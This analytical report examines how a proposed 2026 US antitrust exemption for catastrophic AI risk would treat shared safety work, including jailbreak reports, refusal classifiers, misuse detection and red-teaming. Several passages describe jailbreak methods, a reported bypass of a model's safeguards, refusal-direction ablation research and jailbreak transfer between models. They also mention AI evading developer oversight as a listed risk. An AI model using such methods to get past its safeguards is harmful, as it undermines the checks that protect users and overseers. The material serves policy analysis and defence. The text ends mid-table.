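# How an antitrust exemption limited to catastrophic AI risk would treat safeguards that also prevent ordinary harm

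## The antitrust rule, the exemption and the four safeguards

Antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to compete less, for instance by fixing prices or dividing up customers. An antitrust exemption is a statute under which defined conduct does not violate that law. In 2026, US lawyers and members of Congress proposed such exemptions for AI companies that want to work together on safety. They had extreme outcomes in mind: help with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. A catastrophic-risk-only exemption covers only cooperation against listed harms of this kind.

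Much AI misuse, such as fraud, harassment, stalking and sexual abuse imagery, causes ordinary harm, meaning harm below the catastrophic line, however grave it is for the victim. AI companies often use the same tools to prevent both ordinary and catastrophic harm. For example, a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents may also block requests for phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. A measure that reduces both kinds of harm is a dual-purpose safeguard, and a law that shields cooperation only against catastrophe has to settle how to treat such safeguards.

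### What Section 1 forbids, and who can sue

The central American antitrust rule, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would outlaw much of commerce, since nearly any contract restrains somebody, so courts read it as a ban on unreasonable restraints. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes the two standards courts usually apply. Nakedly anticompetitive agreements, such as price fixing and market allocation, are illegal per se, which means that once a plaintiff proves the agreement, the court does not consider whether it had benefits. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, under which a court weighs their harm to competition against their benefits to competition. Safety benefits do not automatically count in that comparison, which is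 a problem for companies that cooperate only for safety.

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so it doesn't cover a company that publishes a security flaw or holds back a model on its own initiative. If two rivals make that decision together, it may be illegal, and some safety measures resemble conduct that courts condemn. Felstead's hardest case is a coordinated pause, in which each company tells the others when a model fails a safety test and all of them stop development until they have dealt with the risk. Felstead thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but on its face it is an agreement among competitors to produce less.

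Both government enforcers and private plaintiffs can bring antitrust cases. The Department of Justice enforces the Sherman Act in civil and criminal proceedings, though it generally reserves criminal prosecution for naked cartels. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge the same conduct under its own statute, and state attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. Private plaintiffs can sue under Section 4 of the Clayton Act, the 1914 statute that supplements the Sherman Act, if an antitrust violation has injured their "business or property". A customer who paid too much or a rival whom the other firms shut out could qualify, provided that the loss results from reduced competition.

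A private plaintiff who wins recovers three times the proven loss, known as treble damages, plus a reasonable attorney's fee. Each participant in the agreement is liable for the whole amount and has no right under federal law to make the others pay their share. Suppose three companies share information and a court finds that the arrangement unlawfully cost their customers $40 million. The judgment is $120 million, and the customers can collect all of it from any one of the companies.

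That exposure explains why a general counsel might veto a project that would probably survive a court challenge. Felstead argues that uncertainty alone can deter companies, and the Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) makes the same claim about threat assessments, testing and safeguards. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, has published a similar argument. The direct evidence is weaker than this agreement suggests. Felstead names no project that a company dropped on legal advice. The closest example is the joint evaluation that OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2025. It covered only publicly released models, which Felstead says was "potentially" because work on unreleased ones would have attracted regulators' attention. Trade secrecy would explain the choice about as well. Still, this kind of deterrence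 is hard to observe, because companies don't announce the projects their lawyers stop.

### Exemptions, defences, smaller damages and guidance

"Antitrust protection" can mean several different things, and how much a company gains depends on which one it has.

An exemption removes the violation itself, so neither the government nor a private plaintiff has an antitrust claim over the conduct it covers. The usual model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA), under which companies do not violate the antitrust laws by exchanging cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. CISA's protection lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing it. Schiff's office says that AI threat-sharing has no equivalent protection today. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that CISA's existing wording already covers part of what AI companies would share, but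 would still want an express provision.

An exemption can take the form of an affirmative defence, which requires the company relying on it to prove the facts that excuse its conduct. The one detailed federal proposal of 2026 takes this form. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), called the Schiff-Banks bill after its sponsors, requires the company to prove its good faith and purpose. This makes a large practical difference, because a plaintiff can often take a case through document requests and depositions before a court decides whether the defence holds, and the company needs records showing why it acted as it did.

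Some statutes reduce antitrust liability without removing it. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees qualifying joint ventures the rule of reason, so courts cannot condemn them per se. It also limits damages to the actual loss and allows recovery of attorneys' fees. In the example above, damages would fall from $120 million to $40 million. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify, since the statutory definition of a joint venture includes experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover a joint pause.

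Agency guidance is weaker still. It describes how the Department of Justice and the FTC intend to enforce the law, but it doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their long-standing guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which included "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. A company can still ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter about a particular proposal. The letter can reassure the company about the Department's own plans, but it doesn't prevent a customer or an excluded rival from suing.

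### Where statutes draw the catastrophic line

An exemption for catastrophic risk needs to define that risk. No antitrust statute does, but recent AI safety laws do, so a drafter would naturally start with them. California enacted its law in September 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, has an unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53* (2025). New York followed with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, was introduced on 23 July 2026 and is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

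All three texts start from the same definition of a catastrophic risk, which is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to mass casualties or very large property loss by doing one of a few listed things. All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Federal FRONTIER Act (bill) |
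|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 people | More than 50 people | More than 50 people |
| Or damage to, or loss of, property | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Help with weapons | "Expert-level" help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Same as California | Help "not publicly available" in developing or releasing any of those, or a cyber weapon |
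| Acts by the model without meaningful human oversight | Cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it | Same as California | Same in substance |
| Loss of control | Model evades its developer or user | Same as California | Same in substance |
| Antitrust immunity | None | None | None |

The numbers in the table are less settled than they look. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported that an earlier New York bill set the threshold at 100 or more people, roughly double the figure in the final law. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the federal figure as "50+", although the bill requires more than 50. Legislators chose these figures, which don't mark any change in the technology, and another legislature could choose different ones.

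The definitions also don't divide neatly by type of crime. All three include fraud, because the listed acts include "theft by false pretense". If a model acting without supervision defrauded its victims of more than a billion dollars in one incident, that would be a catastrophe under each text. A criminal's use of a model to write phishing emails fits the definitions less well, because a human is directing the work and losses spread across thousands of victims are hard to call a single incident.

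Information about weapons can also fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, because each text excludes information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A chatbot that repeats what any chemistry textbook contains therefore hasn't created a catastrophic risk, even if the subject is nerve gas. For weapons, the test is uplift, meaning the ability that the model adds to what a person already had.

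A drafter need not copy any of these three definitions. The Schiff-Banks bill, for example, lists its covered risks without a casualty or money threshold. But the definitions show how much the exemption's scope depends on what "catastrophic" means. Whether the exemption protects a piece of shared information may depend on the model's size, the number of foreseeable victims, the degree of human direction and what is already on the internet. The engineer who sends the information may know none of these for certain.

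These laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the authorities, within 15 days in California and within 72 hours under the other two texts. The federal bill adds outside audits, licensed verification organisations for the very largest developers, and emergency orders that the Secretary of Commerce could use to halt work on a model.

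SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act do not grant antitrust immunity. SB 53 and the RAISE Act each provide that their duties apply in addition to those under other law. The only immunity in the FRONTIER Act protects licensed verification organisations, not developers, from suits over catastrophes involving models the organisations assessed.

This leaves a gap because all three texts call for a developer's framework to address industry best practices (SB 53 and the RAISE Act refer to industry consensus), and rivals usually need to talk to each other to reach a consensus. A company may also have a legal duty to report an incident to a state agency but no antitrust protection if it tells a competitor whose model has the same weakness.

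### Four safeguards that do not sort by severity

The information that AI companies would most plausibly exchange concerns four kinds of protective work.

A jailbreak report describes an input or method that makes a model give help its developer trained it to refuse. It also lists the affected models and the fix, if known. The report helps a rival respond faster, because a method that works on one company's model may work on another's.

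A refusal classifier is a separate model that scores prompts or answers for prohibited content and can block them. Companies could pool the labelled examples used to train it and the written policies that define what it should catch.

Misuse detection means finding abusive users or campaigns from patterns across accounts and conversations. Someone banned by one company can open an account the same day with a competitor that has no record of their past behavior.

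Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model do harm. Other developers can learn from the results which attacks to expect, and if the model is unreleased, the results also reveal something about what it can do.

Each of these safeguards can help prevent both chemical weapons and romance scams. A jailbreak may work on many subjects, one classifier may cover several prohibited topics, and a stolen account is suspicious whatever it is used for. The four safeguards differ in how far a company can separate the catastrophic part from the rest and what it gives up by doing so. A sensible immunity rule has to account for these differences.

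### The agreement between Alder, Birch and Cedar

Alder, Birch and Cedar are invented companies. Each develops its own frontier model, and they compete for the same customers. They sign an agreement with four clauses:

1. Each company will send the others its jailbreak reports.
2. They will pool training data for refusal classifiers, along with the policies that define prohibited content.
3. They will share signals about accounts they have banned for misuse.
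4. They will exchange red-team results on models they have not yet released.

A suspicious antitrust lawyer would find the first clause nearly harmless, because it concerns defects that all three companies want to repair, but would worry more about each of the others. The second could become a joint decision about what the products will and won't do, when customers might have preferred a choice. Under the third, a business that Alder bans by mistake may be refused by Birch and Cedar too, which would look to that business like a boycott. Under the fourth, each company learns what its rivals are about to sell, and perhaps when. These concerns don't make the agreement unlawful, but they show why a safety motive alone wouldn't settle whether it is lawful.

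The first report under clause 1 comes from Alder. Its red team got Alder's model to comply with forbidden requests by hiding them inside innocent-looking tasks. The testers tried this on three subjects, and the model gave help with making a nerve agent, wrote a phishing email, and produced a sexual image of a real person.

Under the statutory definitions, the nerve agent result counts as a catastrophic risk if the help was expert-level and went beyond what is publicly available, which Alder's chemists may need a week to establish. The phishing result almost certainly does not count, because a human asked for the email and would send it. The image does not count, however many people suffer the same treatment, because it is not on the list of acts and humiliation is neither death nor loss of property.

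Alder has one method to report, one of the method's three known uses is catastrophic, and Birch and Cedar want the report today. If an exemption limited to catastrophic risk covers the exchange, the three companies no longer need to consider Section 1. If it does not, the exchange may still be legal, but ordinary antitrust law applies. A court would most likely apply the rule of reason, and a plaintiff who persuaded the court that the arrangement harmed competition could still ask for three times its loss.

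## The 2026 Schiff-Banks bill and its "exclusive purpose" rule

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Schiff-Banks bill as S. 5105 on 23 July 2026. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced the House companion, H.R. 9914, the same day with eight colleagues from both parties. The House sent it to its Judiciary Committee.

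Suppose the bill was already law when Alder, Birch and Cedar signed their agreement, and a business that buys from all three sues them under Section 1. The companies would plead the exemption. They would have to show that they were addressing a risk on the bill's list, in a way the bill protects, and for almost no other reason.

### The six covered risks

The exemption reaches only a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". In the U.S. Senate text, that means the potential for any of the following:

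1. A "covered nation", or an entity it controls, steals, distils, weaponises, develops or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
2. AI substantially helps someone develop or deploy a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or makes its operators lose control of it, with a likely significant impact on security or on national public health or safety.
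4. AI substantially reduces the ability of its developer, its operator or a government authority to oversee it, contain it or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of anything in items 1 to 4.
6. An AI system is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of anything in items 1 to 5, or that benefits a covered nation.

The covered nations are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Distilling a model means training a new one on its answers, which can reproduce much of the original's ability at a fraction of the cost.

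The list does not include ordinary harms, and it has no catch-all for other serious harms. It is otherwise broader than the California and New York definitions of catastrophic risk, because it applies to models of any size and has no exception for information that people can already find elsewhere. Alder's chemists would still have to judge whether the model's help with the nerve agent was substantial, but they would not have to check whether the same information was publicly available.

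The bill could cover some ordinary crime. It doesn't define "offensive cyber weapon", so a lawyer could argue that a phishing email carrying malware is part of one. Ransomware that shuts down a hospital network may count as a disruption of critical infrastructure. It is harder to argue that the bill covers a stolen account. The definition of unauthorised access includes any unauthorised use of AI, but the access must also create one of the other listed risks or benefit a covered nation.

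Loss of oversight is the most loosely defined item. Arguably, a user who tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards has reduced the developer's ability to control it. If a court accepted that argument, nearly every form of misuse would become a covered risk, and the careful limits in the other items would have little effect. This is a good reason to expect a court to reject the argument.

### Sharing information and agreeing to slow down

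The bill protects companies when they exchange information or assistance relating to a covered risk, and when they agree to delay or limit AI to reduce such risks.

"Assistance" includes software, hardware, data and personnel, so besides describing a problem to Birch, Alder could give it a working classifier or lend it an engineer. The companies need not tell the government about exchanges of this kind. The information only has to relate to a covered risk, which is easy to show. Alder's jailbreak report probably qualifies because of the nerve agent result alone.

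The protection for delays extends to limits on the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI, so it would cover the coordinated pause that Felstead thought both valuable and legally dangerous. Before they start, the companies must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't need the Department's approval, and the bill sets no waiting period, so they could begin the pause the same day.

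The Department must withhold the notice from the public and may use it only in deciding whether to seek an injunction and in pursuing one. Customers therefore might not learn that several companies have agreed to hold back a product.

The sponsors' summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, blurs the difference between the two activities by stating that companies must notify the Department before "any coordinated action". The bill itself requires notice only for delays and limits. A company that relied on the summary might file notices it doesn't owe, or hold back an urgent warning while its lawyers prepared a notice.

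### What each company would have to prove

Each company that claims the exemption must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" the bill protects, so proof of Alder's motives wouldn't necessarily exempt Cedar.

A company that receives information must also use it for a covered purpose and have reasonable internal controls that limit other uses. These conditions make sense for commercial secrets. If Alder's red-team results reveal what its next model can do, Birch's safety staff shouldn't pass them to the colleagues who set Birch's prices and launch dates.

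These controls make less sense for a jailbreak. Once Birch understands the method, it would naturally block it everywhere, including for phishing and sexual images. The bill doesn't require Birch to use the report only against covered risks, and the controls have to limit other uses, not prevent all of them, so Birch can argue that the bill allows a repair with wider benefits. Still, a company that wanted to be legally safe would have to write a policy restricting its own use of a safety fix, which is an odd thing for a safety law to encourage.

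### How much ordinary safety is too much?

The bill defines an exclusive purpose as one with "not more than an insubstantial part of the relevant action being for other purposes". This is looser than the everyday meaning of "exclusive", which allows no other purpose at all. But a substantial second purpose still rules out the exemption, even if it is less important than the covered one. Alder could prove that weapons were its main reason for sending the report and still lose the exemption because stopping fraud was also a substantial reason.

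This is why the exemption's coverage of dual-purpose safeguards depends heavily on the definition. The bill doesn't specify when a second benefit becomes a second purpose, or how a court should decide whether a purpose is insubstantial.

Alder's report shows how much discretion this leaves the court. Two of its three results concern ordinary harm, so Alder would lose if the court simply counted them. If the court weighed them by severity, Alder would win, because the nerve agent result outweighs the other two. But far more people want to send phishing emails than to make nerve agents, so Alder would lose again if the court considered who will use the method.

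The phrase "relevant action" is also uncertain, since it could mean sending one report, carrying out one clause, or making the whole agreement. If it means making the whole agreement, the companies' interest in fraudulent accounts under clause 3 could count against the jailbreak reports they exchange under clause 1.

Alder's best argument is that the definition concerns an action's purpose rather than its effects. If Alder sent the report because of the nerve agent, it didn't acquire a second purpose just by knowing that the repair would also stop phishing. This seems the more natural reading of the text, and a court sympathetic to safety work would probably adopt it.

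But Alder has to prove its purpose with its own records. Even one message from the fraud team saying the exchange would be useful for its work would help the plaintiff. A cautious lawyer might tell Alder to delete the phishing and image results before sending the report, and to keep the fraud team out of the discussion. Birch and Cedar would then receive a less useful warning, even though the deleted results had nothing to do with prices, output or any other aspect of competition.

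### Conduct that stays outside, and the government's injunction

Even companies that exchange information for the right purpose get no protection for price fixing, market allocation, boycotts, monopolisation, attempts to monopolise, or exchanges of price or cost information. The bill doesn't define a boycott, so it is unclear whether companies that share the names of users they have banned could be accused of one.

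These exclusions apply to exchanges of information and assistance but not to agreements to delay or limit AI, although the sponsors' summary lists them without that qualification. The drafters may have thought they couldn't extend the exclusions to such agreements, because a joint delay restricts output and an agreement to release a model only to selected customers can resemble a boycott. The requirements of good faith and exclusive purpose still apply, so a price increase disguised as a safety pause wouldn't be exempt, but a judge would have to recognize the disguise.

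The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction against conduct that violates the antitrust laws. The exemption doesn't block an injunction if the companies fail to prove their defence, or if the Attorney General shows that their actions are reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall, whatever the companies intended. A pause might increase those risks if it let a less careful foreign developer take the lead.

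Only covered risks count in that second situation. If a joint pause delayed a better fraud filter and thousands of people lost their savings, the Attorney General couldn't use those losses to defeat a defence the companies had proved. Companies therefore can't earn the exemption by preventing ordinary harm or lose it by causing such harm.

### From the 2025 proposal to the July bill

The Law Reform Institute, which develops legislative proposals, worked out a version of the bill in 2025, before the political excitement of summer 2026, and later advised the sponsors' offices. The institute's contributors disclose this in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a Just Security article that is also the fullest public argument for the bill.

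In June 2026, Latta proposed a version as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) is dated 18 June, the last day members could submit amendments. It has the same basic structure as the July bill but differs in several important ways.

| | Latta amendment, June 2026 | Schiff-Banks bill, July 2026 |
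|---|---|---|
| What must be almost entirely for a covered purpose | The use of the information or assistance | The "relevant action" |
| Protection for joint delays | Exchanges of information or assistance to coordinate a delay | Coordination and agreements to delay |
| Who receives notice of a delay | Attorney General and FTC | Assistant Attorney General for antitrust |
| Misuse by a covered nation | Theft, weaponisation, training, development or deployment | Same, plus distillation |
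| Effects of infrastructure failure | Security, economic security, public health or safety | Same, without economic security |
| Self-improving AI | "Reasonable" risk of a listed consequence | "Substantial" risk of a listed consequence |
| Ground for an injunction despite the exemption | Officials determine that companies acted in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive | Companies fail to prove their defence, or the Attorney General shows an overall increase in covered risks |

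The change in the purpose wording matters most for dual-purpose safeguards. The June text allowed only an insubstantial part of the *use* of the information to be for other purposes. Birch's repair would have been hard to defend under that rule, because it would mostly stop people who had no interest in weapons. The July wording gives Alder more room to argue that it acted because of the nerve agent and that the other benefits were incidental.

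The sponsors may have made the change for a different reason. The July bill protects the agreement to delay as well as the talks about it, and a definition based on action fits both, while one based on the use of information doesn't fit an agreement.

Dropping economic security made ordinary harm slightly harder to fit under the bill. Under the June text, companies might have argued that AI-driven fraud could disrupt the payment system badly enough to threaten the national economy. They would now have to show a likely impact on security or on public health or safety. Explicitly mentioning distillation widened the list only a little, because the June text already covered automated querying designed to copy a model.

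The new injunction rule gives companies firmer protection. Under the June text, the Attorney General or the FTC could remove the immunity altogether by making a determination. The July text requires the Attorney General to persuade a court, and its special rule for increased risk affects only the government's suit for an injunction.

### What the supporters want it for

The supporters' main example is distillation by Chinese companies. The sponsors' summary reports that Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Each American company sees only the part of such a campaign that reaches its own systems, so rivals could learn more by comparing account details, network addresses and patterns of behaviour.

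Just Security quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meserole said that members had to be cautious even when discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it because of antitrust concerns. His testimony is better evidence than a general complaint about uncertainty because he named a specific discussion that members avoided. However, the Forum's members would benefit from the exemption.

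Supporters also want to protect staggered releases. If one company gives a powerful model only to trusted customers while a rival sells a similar one to anyone, a foreign lab can copy the rival's model instead. To prevent this, the companies would need to act together, which carries the same legal risk as a joint pause. Just Security raises the same problem for companies that want to give the government more than 30 days to examine a model before its release but fear losing ground to rivals that don't.

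According to Just Security, the existing ways to get legal assurance are too slow for this work because a Justice Department business review often takes months. Just Security also argues that an exemption would help small developers, which have fewer lawyers and don't belong to the Forum.

These arguments are reasonable, but the leading example avoids the bill's hardest problem, which is proving an exclusive purpose. A company can usually do that easily when it shares information about a Chinese distillation campaign, but it may have great difficulty when it shares a general method for defeating safeguards.

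The sponsors list Google, the Software & Information Industry Association and the advocacy group Encode AI among the bill's supporters. In a syndicated report that NDTV Profit carried in September, however, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need a waiver for the safety work they had begun together. In the same report, FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson said that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption and accused AI companies of seeking barriers against new competitors. The bill imposes no licence or other burden on newcomers, but it doesn't require established companies to admit them to a sharing group.

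### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The exemption is not law. As of late July, the American Institute of Physics' legislative tracker listed no action on the Senate bill beyond its introduction (*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026), and it listed none on the House bill either. The sponsors had a more realistic chance of passing the exemption in 2026 through the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as legislation it has to pass.

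It is unclear whether the House included Latta's amendment. The House passed its version on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, and Latta introduced his separate bill the next day. The timing suggests that the House had left his amendment out, but members sometimes introduce a separate bill as a backup. MeriTalk's account of the technology provisions mentions a programme for reporting AI incidents in the Defense Department but no antitrust exemption.

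Press reports conflict on the status of the Schiff-Banks legislation in the Senate. In mid-September, a syndicated story in NDTV Profit cited an unnamed person who said that the legislation "has been folded into" a defence bill. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption earlier in the year, before negotiations. The word "sought" in the headline and the past tense in the story suggest that the provision had since been removed, or at least that it might be. Both reports could be accurate if the unnamed person was describing an earlier draft.

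If senators did secure the provision before the summer recess, it was probably in the committee's version. MeriTalk reported that a vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed on 14 July, so at that point the Senate had no version of its own to take into negotiations with the House.

The final text of the defence bill was still open on 1 December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described continuing efforts to add chip export restrictions to it. Negotiators can add or remove provisions in such a bill until the last days of negotiation, so the September reports are a poor guide to the outcome.

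This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the defence bill becomes law with the exemption in it, it won't matter whether the separate Schiff-Banks bill passes. Otherwise S. 5105 and H.R. 9914 will expire, and so will the defence bill if Congress hasn't passed it. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce the proposal in the new Congress, and the committees would start over. The sponsors could keep the July text or change the purpose rule.

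The new Congress will have Democratic majorities in both chambers, which could help Schiff. Lau and colleagues also report that Representatives George Whitesides and Nathaniel Moran, two cosponsors of the House bill, will help lead a new bipartisan caucus that plans to write and advance AI legislation. Neither fact guarantees a second attempt, and antitrust officials will still have their doubts after the bill expires.

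## Jailbreak reports and red-team results

Whether the Schiff-Banks bill protects Alder's report depends on what Alder puts in it. Some of the report is specifically about nerve agents, phishing or sexual images, and the rest is about a weakness in the model that isn't tied to any subject.

### The fields of a jailbreak report

AI companies have no standard form for these reports, but a rival that wants to repair its own model needs roughly the following.

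| Field | What Alder would enter | Tied to one type of harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | How the method gets past the model's defences | No |
| Models affected | The versions on which the method works, and any rival models Alder has tried | No |
| Test questions | The three forbidden requests | Yes |
| Harmful outputs | The model's three answers | Yes |
| Severity | How much the answers help an attacker, and how widely the method works | Partly |
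| Fix | The change to training or filters that stops the method | Usually not |

Birch and Cedar would get most of the benefit from learning what the weakness is and how to fix it. They also need some test questions, because Birch can only tell whether its model has the same weakness by asking it for something forbidden. Birch could use the phishing question for a first check and leave questions about nerve agents to its specialists.

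The harmful outputs are the least useful part of a report for fixing the vulnerability. They prove that the jailbreak works and let chemists judge how dangerous the answer was, but companies shouldn't share a usable recipe for a nerve agent. Alder can describe how detailed the answer was without sharing the answer itself.

A full set of red-team results would record how often the testers tried each subject, how often their attacks succeeded, and how often the model refused harmless requests. It might also measure what the model can do with its refusals switched off, which is information about the product as much as about its safety.

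A June 2026 case shows how companies fill in some of these fields. Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of the report, the US government placed export controls on the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

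Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic therefore judged the jailbreak minor. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

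Severity is the field most likely to cause an argument. Adam Gleave, who leads the safety non-profit FAR.AI, has reported weaknesses to many developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he and his coauthors complain that companies listen but dispute the severity and don't promise to act.

To reduce such disputes, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale combines four scores:

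- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort an attack then requires
- how easily an attacker could find the method

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores.

The draft covers only cyber misuse, so its breadth score counts hacking tasks, and a method with the top score might not help a romance scammer. Under an exemption limited to catastrophic risk, Alder would also need to record which other types of harm the method enables, since the scale leaves this out.

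### Whether one weakness opens many kinds of harm

If models refused each subject through a separate mechanism, Alder could classify a weakness as specific to phishing. Research on the internals of language models suggests that this is often impossible, at least in small models whose weights anyone can download.

A language model represents a prompt as long lists of numbers. Researchers look for "directions", patterns in those numbers that they can strengthen or remove to see how the model's behaviour changes. *Minionese* (2026) recounts that in 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controlled refusal. Models stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed it, and refused harmless ones when they added it.

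Later work complicated this result. Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions could control refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) distinguished the direction that marks a request as harmful from the one that produces a refusal. In Llama 2, the similarity between the two was only about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similarity of no more than 0.10 at any layer of a multilingual model. A jailbreak can therefore suppress the refusal while the model's internal signal still marks the request as harmful.

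The most useful experiment for Alder's problem is in Joad, Hawasly and colleagues' *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026). They calculated a direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, drawn from four public test sets. Some kinds concerned harm, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others did not, such as declining to answer a question that left out necessary information. The eleven directions clearly differed, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6.

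The researchers then altered three small models and tested them on 200 prompts. Strengthening any of the directions had nearly the same effect, making the models refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Removing the safety direction made refusals of hate speech, criminal requests and other harmful content all collapse. The models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests they would normally decline for reasons unrelated to harm.

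Joad and colleagues concluded that the different directions mostly affect how a model refuses, not whether it does. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) supports this for one of the same models. When researchers injected a direction taken from refusals of harmful content into requests for the model's hidden instructions, the model still refused but in different words.

None of the eleven categories separates weapons from fraud, so the experiment doesn't directly show that safeguards against the two fail together. The researchers also changed the models' internals, which a customer typing into a chatbot can't do. The results make a general weakness likely but don't prove that a particular jailbreak is general.

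Models represent the type of harm internally. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a simple readout on 10,583 harmful prompts and tested it on 982 others. The readout could distinguish ten categories of harm from the same internal state that produced a single refusal score. Its average accuracy score was 0.937, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A developer could presumably use this information to defend some subjects more heavily than others, even if ordinary safety training makes little use of it.

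Frontier developers add extra defences for particular subjects. Anthropic, for example, uses separate classifiers for cyber misuse that don't cover ordinary scams. A method that defeats a model's trained refusals might therefore work for phishing but fail for nerve agents, because another filter catches the request. So success on a heavily defended subject is better evidence of a general weakness than success on phishing.

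Real jailbreaks vary widely in breadth. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which expose only borderline requests that it blocks as a precaution, from narrow harmful ones, which expose one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak opens a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic reported that internal and outside testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Alder therefore has to test its method on several subjects, and can't assume that the method is general just because models tend to share one refusal mechanism across subjects.

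Whether Birch and Cedar have the same weakness is a separate question. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open-weight models from three families. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs, and collected ten answers to each input from every model. They also measured how similarly the models represented a set of harmless prompts.

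The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses. The relationship was stronger among the models with at least 14 billion parameters. However, none had more than 70 billion, and the study doesn't show how well jailbreaks transfer between today's commercial systems with all their filters running.

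There is also some evidence that the refusal mechanism differs between developers. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared four models. In two of them, refusal appeared to depend on a signal of harm, although for one the evidence was only a correlation. In another it depended on broader moral content, and the result for the fourth was unclear. Alder's report might describe Cedar's problem exactly or be of no use to Cedar, and Cedar can't find out without seeing it.

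### What OpenAI and Anthropic tested in 2025

The best-documented exchange of red-team results between rivals is the OpenAI–Anthropic exercise of summer 2025. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and relaxed some external filters on its own models so that the other's tests could run. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They showed each other the results before publishing them on 27 August.

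Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported Anthropic's half of the joint exercise in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, and OpenAI (2025) reported its own half. Much of what the two companies tested doesn't correspond to any risk the bill covers.

| What the companies tested | Who ran the tests | Nearest covered risk |
|---|---|---|
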